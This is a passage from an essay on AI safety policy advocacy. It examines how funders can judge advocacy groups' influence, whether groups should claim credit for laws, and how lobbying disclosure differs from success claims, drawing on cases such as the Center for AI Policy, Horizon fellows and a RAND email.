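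### What funders can use instead

The simplest substitute for a public claim is a private report. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, said in a May 2025 fundraising appeal that three congressional offices had accepted the Center's edits to their draft bills. He would not name the offices because that would be "a serious breach of DC norms". None of the bills passed. A funder could have asked for the names in confidence and compared the drafts before and after the edits. That would be much better evidence than the public claim and would embarrass nobody.

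Private reports still come from the group that wants the money, and rivals can't dispute claims they never see. The funder may not judge the claims strictly either, because it chose the grantee. Schmitt told Firetail that much evaluation is "just self-justification". Confidential material can also become public, as Matheny's remarks to his staff at RAND did. Small donors never see private reports, and Green-Lowe was appealing to them because large donors had refused him.

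Green-Lowe also offered numbers, including 406 congressional meetings in less than two years. *Advocacy Evaluation* (2012), an article in the journal *Health Promotion Practice*, treats such counts as necessary but warns that they may reveal little about whether an advocate influenced anyone. Green-Lowe partly conceded this, writing that congressional offices will humour almost any group with a meeting or two. He put more weight on the senior staff who came back to ask for advice.

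Officials could be asked which groups influenced them, but their endorsements are a poor measure of influence. Three offices had quoted the Center in their press releases, which at least shows that they didn't mind the association. But politicians like to present their policies as their own, as the senators' offices showed when Politico asked about their Horizon fellows, and a staffer loses nothing by praising a helpful group. Relying on endorsements would also favour the agreeable adviser whom Segerie's critic worried about.

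Other advocates know more, and Teles and Schmitt thought a group's reputation among its peers was probably the most important thing for a funder to learn. They also thought it was the hardest, because competitors judge too harshly and friends too kindly. The Center for AI Policy's history shows how much reputation can affect funding. In 2024, according to Green-Lowe, several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025 the major funders turned him down, some of them because third parties had told them the Center was not a good use of money, and none gave a specific criticism he could answer. The Center later closed, as *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* records.

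Green-Lowe complained in his series *An Activist View of AI Governance* that AI safety funders used "excessively informal procedures". He was not neutral, and the funders may have been right about the Center. People who criticise a group often want to stay anonymous, and funders have little to gain from publishing what they hear. But nobody can correct a verdict that the group can't see, and the invisible work that Segerie's reader complained about has the same defect.

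Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King, of the Walton Family Foundation, argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that funders can judge advocacy by independent evidence if they agree on the measures with the grantee beforehand. Their example is a 2009 report on teacher quality that the foundation had helped to fund. Arne Duncan, the education secretary, cited it in a speech, and they took this as "clear and objective evidence" of impact. The citation shows that Duncan found the report useful, but he may have held the same view before he read it. The foundation was also judging its own grant.

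Segerie uses a similar measure for CeSIA, counting how often official documents that will change policy cite its recommendations. He reports an objection from Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, which briefs legislators about AI risk. Alfour argues that officials cite language they already find acceptable, so a high count may show that a group has adapted to them. A funder who paid groups per citation would therefore get uncontroversial recommendations.

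Checkable outcomes can at least be examined by critics too, and they become more informative with time. Teles and Schmitt advised funders to consider whether a policy lasts. A group that took credit for Executive Order 14110 in late 2023 would have had to revise its claim within fifteen months, because the order was revoked. Teles and Schmitt also advised funders to spread their money across many groups, expect most bets to fail, and judge whole organisations over years. Doing that well takes grant officers who are close to the politics and know whom officials listen to. A foundation with such staff would spot inflated claims more easily, but it would also look more like the network that Bordelon described.

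## The objection that restraint becomes secrecy

The main objection to the norm is that outsiders can't tell whether a group that says nothing about its part in a law is being considerate to officials or hiding something. The group itself also decides which facts would count as boasting. Citizens have a legitimate interest in a group's influence, as well as in its money and affiliations. If an outside organisation wrote part of a government order, voters can reasonably want to know, even though the organisation could hardly tell them without seeming to take credit. If the facts come out later, people may trust the group less than if it had boasted.

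Defenders of the norm usually reply that advocates can disclose their funding, affiliations, meetings and proposals without claiming any results. This answers most of the critics' complaints, but it works less well for meetings and fails when the fact to be disclosed is who wrote the law.

### What Politico's critics wanted to know

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said that paying congressional fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or leading AI firms. He wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from", and asked readers to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby group, using a seemingly independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional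 offices. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said "it's all kind of hidden" and worried that Congress would adopt policies without knowing about the conflicts of interest behind them.

Both men wanted more information about funding and affiliations, which the norm allows, and neither complained that anyone had boasted. The charge of concealment was only partly right, since Horizon named its fellows and Open Philanthropy published its grants. But a congressional aide who works beside a fellow won't necessarily look up who funds the institute that pays the fellow's salary, and some figures were not public. Mike Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since its first grant. He said the number was "in flux" because fellows and their hosts could choose to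 extend for another year, though he could presumably have given the total to date.

Disclosure would not satisfy every critic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows should not work at all on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. In the EA Forum thread *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, several readers thought the article unfair, but one called its point about conflicts of interest "very reasonable". The same reader had a 70% hunch that Horizon would not look unusually risky compared with other foundations and companies that advise Congress.

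The best evidence of concealment is the RAND researcher's email about licensing AI developers. Jeff Alstott sent it on 19 April 2023 to several members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups set up by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. He wanted licences to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. He wrote that the plan was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep both the document and its "attribution" off the public internet. Politico learned of the email and reported the request.

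RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email's contents and said Alstott wanted the document kept confidential "because it was not yet final". This is plausible, since people who circulate drafts often want comments before strangers start quoting them. But by his own account some 40 congressional staffers already had the plan. If it was ready for them to act on, it was arguably ready to publish, marked as a draft. RAND's leadership also soon made its views public. By October, Matheny had recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. The secrecy therefore gained RAND little, and it gave Politico a better story than the plan alone would have.

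Alstott asked people not to connect him with a proposal that he had every right to make. The norm against claiming credit doesn't require this, and there is no sign that he had it in mind. Still, people who get used to keeping quiet about their results may easily start to do the same with their requests.

### Critics inside the field

Later in 2023, two people inside the field made a similar complaint in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (Habryka and Jimenez, 2023), a discussion of how open people who fear human extinction from AI should be when they deal with government. Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong. Olivia Jimenez had moved to Washington, which had made her more sympathetic to people working with officials.

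Habryka objected when people asked others not to mention their beliefs or their links to effective altruism. He did not mind if someone left extinction out of a meeting because it would take too long to explain. He had often heard second-hand that effective altruists in Washington recruited one another into important posts, asked others to keep quiet about how close their connections were, and punished those who talked. He said this behaviour is hard to assess because the people involved have reasons to cover up any problems it causes. Outside Washington, a few people in AI governance had told Jimenez that they would play down their friendship with her if anyone asked, and wanted her to do the same. She disliked that being honest about the friendship would look disloyal.

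Habryka thought the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had changed what effective altruists could reasonably keep private. He believed that Bankman-Fried had been very successful at influencing regulation before the fraud came to light, and he saw little difference between Bankman-Fried's methods and the ones other effective altruists were still using. He thought the public now had a very good reason to want to know who was connected to whom. He feared a "McCarthy-esque" reaction if people discovered that a close-knit group had gained power in government and that they could not trace its members.

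Jimenez thought some discretion was fair, because journalists tended to mention FTX and leave out the movement's serious work on catastrophic risk. She thought people need not bring up their links, but should be honest about them when asked and never ask others to play them down. Both were glad that Politico had published its articles. Jimenez wished the people concerned had told the story first, and she thought the exposure had so far done very little to block their work. She said this before the December feature and well before Cruz's letters, so she may have been too optimistic.

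The dialogue is about affiliations and beliefs, so an advocate could satisfy both speakers without ever claiming credit. Habryka considered writing a public overview of the policy scene that would name people and explain their past plans, which would have been hard without saying who had achieved what. But he expected it to make him many enemies, and he had already promised confidentiality to too many people. A commenter on the dialogue came closer to the question of credit by arguing that society should get to know "who's behind what", and that hiding attribution encourages the hostile kind of politics that advocates complain about.

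Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a case for openness that is entirely about beliefs. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) urged people in AI policy to say plainly how dangerous they think AI is, and wrote that "people can often tell when you're being fishy." His main example was SB 1047, a California bill that, in his description, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one drafter concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have passed. Soares concluded instead that politicians had mistaken the bill for an attempt by established companies to protect themselves, because nobody who truly expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports.

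Soares accepted that the veto was consistent with both explanations. He had better evidence from seeking endorsements for his forthcoming book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Of about seven national security professionals they asked, five gave strong praise. The sample is small, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private were not yet willing to do so in public. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) made the related complaint that policy organisations worry about respectability when most policymakers have never heard of the risk of extinction. Neither argument gives a group a reason to advertise its victories.

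Credit did become an issue in an EA Forum exchange, where Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog in *lukeprog's quick takes*, agreed that people who expect disaster should say so loudly and repeatedly. But he thought that most concrete progress had come from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His tentative examples included the network of national AI safety institutes, the draft EU code of practice, AI companies' own safety policies and the export controls on chips. He named nobody and was giving a personal view, but he was still making a mild credit claim on behalf of insiders, and his job was to fund such people. He also linked them to export controls more plainly than the fellows' profiles that the Washington Examiner used against Horizon did.

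One reply, written after the Republican victory in the 2024 election, criticised much the same list of efforts. The commenter's best guess, made without much confidence, was that they had done more harm than good. In the commenter's view, the export controls were helping to drive an arms race with China, the companies' policies had delayed real regulation, and Executive Order 14110 had polarised opinion by mixing extinction with more immediate political disputes. The commenter suspected that this had happened partly because the work was done in private, where people often couldn't talk about their real motives. The evidence for that link is thin, since open campaigns also fail and the comment did not compare the two.

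But Muehlhauser, who praised insiders, and the commenter, who blamed them, both had to attribute policies to them. If everyone in the field avoided such statements, only people in a few private circles could argue about whether insider work does any good. A ban on claiming credit also makes it harder to assign blame, which adds to the problem Segerie's critic raised, that nobody corrects bad work they can't see.

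Some people are instinctively discreet even about published newspaper articles. *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles on Effective Altruism* (Gaensbauer, 2024), posted on the EA Forum on 21 January 2024, links to a list of Bordelon's reports and the articles they cited. A reader called gergo found it amusing that much of the press took effective altruism for an "illuminati-like movement". But he worried that an unexplained list of critical articles, with speculation about what a journalist would do next, would give that impression.

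Gaensbauer answered that journalists who spin conspiracy theories would do so anyway, and that careful ones would find his explanation in the forum comments. He wanted to show effective altruists how policymakers were likely to see them, and to help anyone who might write a reply. He also doubted that Bordelon was especially hostile to the movement, since Bordelon's reports on other technology lobbies were about as critical. Another commenter thought that people should collect such criticism only in closed, in-person networks, because enemies of the movement would learn too much from an open list. But the list contained no boasts, and newspaper readers could find everything in it. Gergo's complaint was more reasonable, because he mainly wanted an explanation, which a paragraph at the top of the post would have provided.

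### Disclosure without claims of success

American law already requires disclosure of lobbying, but not of its results. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, organisations and firms whose lobbying spending or income exceeds a set amount must register and report every quarter. Bordelon found that the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, which had only just registered, each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023.

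Besides the sums, the filings disclose what a group lobbied for and who did the lobbying. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc*, a page in the non-profit newsroom's database, shows that the Center registered to support legislation against "catastrophic risks" from advanced AI. The Center named its lobbyist, reported that he had lobbied the House of Representatives, and listed one bill, the AI Labeling Act of 2023. It also hired outside lobbyists, whose former government jobs are listed in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*. One had been chief of staff to two Republican congressmen, and another had been a legal fellow with the Senate Democrats' steering committee.

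None of this shows what the lobbying achieved. More recent filings are similar. A *Lobbying Report* (2026) signed that April covers "uncontrolled superintelligence" among other subjects. It lists fourteen bills and six lobbyists, including a former congressman, but not which of the bills the client supported.

The law also leaves a lot undisclosed. The outside lobbyists' registration for the Center for AI Policy described their subject only as "Issues related to artificial intelligence and technology", which doesn't show which policies they lobbied on. Lobbyists round the sums they report to the nearest $10,000, according to ProPublica. Guidance from the U.S. House of Representatives says that since January 2025 an organisation with its own lobbyists need not register if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter. For a lobbying firm, the limit is $3,500 in income. Most importantly,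 these filings generally don't cover grants to think tanks or the salaries of congressional fellows, which were what worried Skaggs and Venkatasubramanian, so a group that disclosed only what the law requires would not have answered their objection.

Readers can use filings to compare one lobby with another. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reported that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 91 and Microsoft had 63. AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026). The roughly $200,000 that the two safety groups spent in late 2023 looks small by comparison. But hostile writers can choose a different total, so a group can't count on disclosure to prevent bad press. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over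 A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article on the Bull Moose Project's report, which counted another $37.8 billion in public pledges from donors around Coefficient Giving.

A hypothetical case illustrates how far advocates can separate disclosure from credit in practice. A small institute advised Senate staff on a bill requiring AI companies to report serious accidents, and the bill has since become law. The wordings below are invented.

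| Where it appears | Credit claim | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | "Our memo got accident reporting into the Senate bill." | "In March we sent Senate staff this memo, which asks for mandatory accident reports. The Example Foundation paid for our work on it." |
| Grant report | "Your grant secured a national accident-reporting rule." | "We spent $90,000 of the Example Foundation's grant on accident reporting. We published one memo and met congressional staff eleven times." |
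| Job advertisement | "Join the team that wrote America's AI accident law." | "You will draft proposals on accident reporting and discuss them with congressional staff. The Example Foundation pays the salary." |

The forum post loses almost nothing. Readers of the second version can open the memo and disagree with it, which they couldn't do with the boast. If the institute added that the Senate bill contains a similar section, that would be true, but most readwould take it as an implied claim of credit. It would be fairer to leave the sentence out or to mention who else had asked for the same thing. An opponent can still compare the memo with the bill, as Cruz did with Alstott's testimony, but can't accuse the institute of hiding its request.

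Rewriting the grant report is much harder. Funders want to know about results, and a report that the institute held eleven meetings doesn't show whether any of them were useful, so the institute would have to give the foundation its evidence of influence privately. Meetings are also harder to disclose than funding, because the other participants may object, and publishing their names might end the meetings. Defenders of the norm understate this difficulty when they list meetings alongside funding as things to disclose.

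The disclosure is probably the better text for the job advertisement anyway, since it tells applicants what they would be doing. A reporter could quote "draft proposals" much as Politico quoted "drafting legislation" from the Open Philanthropy page, but the institute would have nothing to deny or explain away.

The distinction fails when people want to know what role a group played. Suppose the institute's lawyer wrote the paragraph that the Senate adopted. "Our lawyer drafted section 4" answers the question of who wrote the law, but it is also a credit claim, however modestly phrased, because it implies that the institute helped cause the outcome. The institute could avoid boasting with vaguer wording, such as "we provided technical assistance", but it would then be withholding what the lawyer did. Soares faced a mild version of this problem when he mentioned friends who had "helped draft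 SB 1047". He wasn't boasting on their behalf, but he couldn't have explained the disagreement without saying what they had done.

In such cases the institute should say what it did. The public's interest in knowing who writes its laws outweighs an advocacy group's interest in avoiding bad press, and the officials who accepted the text have an even stronger duty to say where it came from. The institute can make disclosure less awkward by publishing its proposed text when it sends it to the Senate, before there is any success to claim. If Alstott had posted his licensing plan in April 2023, marked as a draft, anyone could have compared it with later bills without a leaked email.

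Publishing proposals early gives opponents time to organise, and some officials won't take advice that their critics can read at the same time. A group may decide to keep its proposals private for these reasons. That is sometimes defensible, but the group is doing it to be more effective and shouldn't describe it as modesty.
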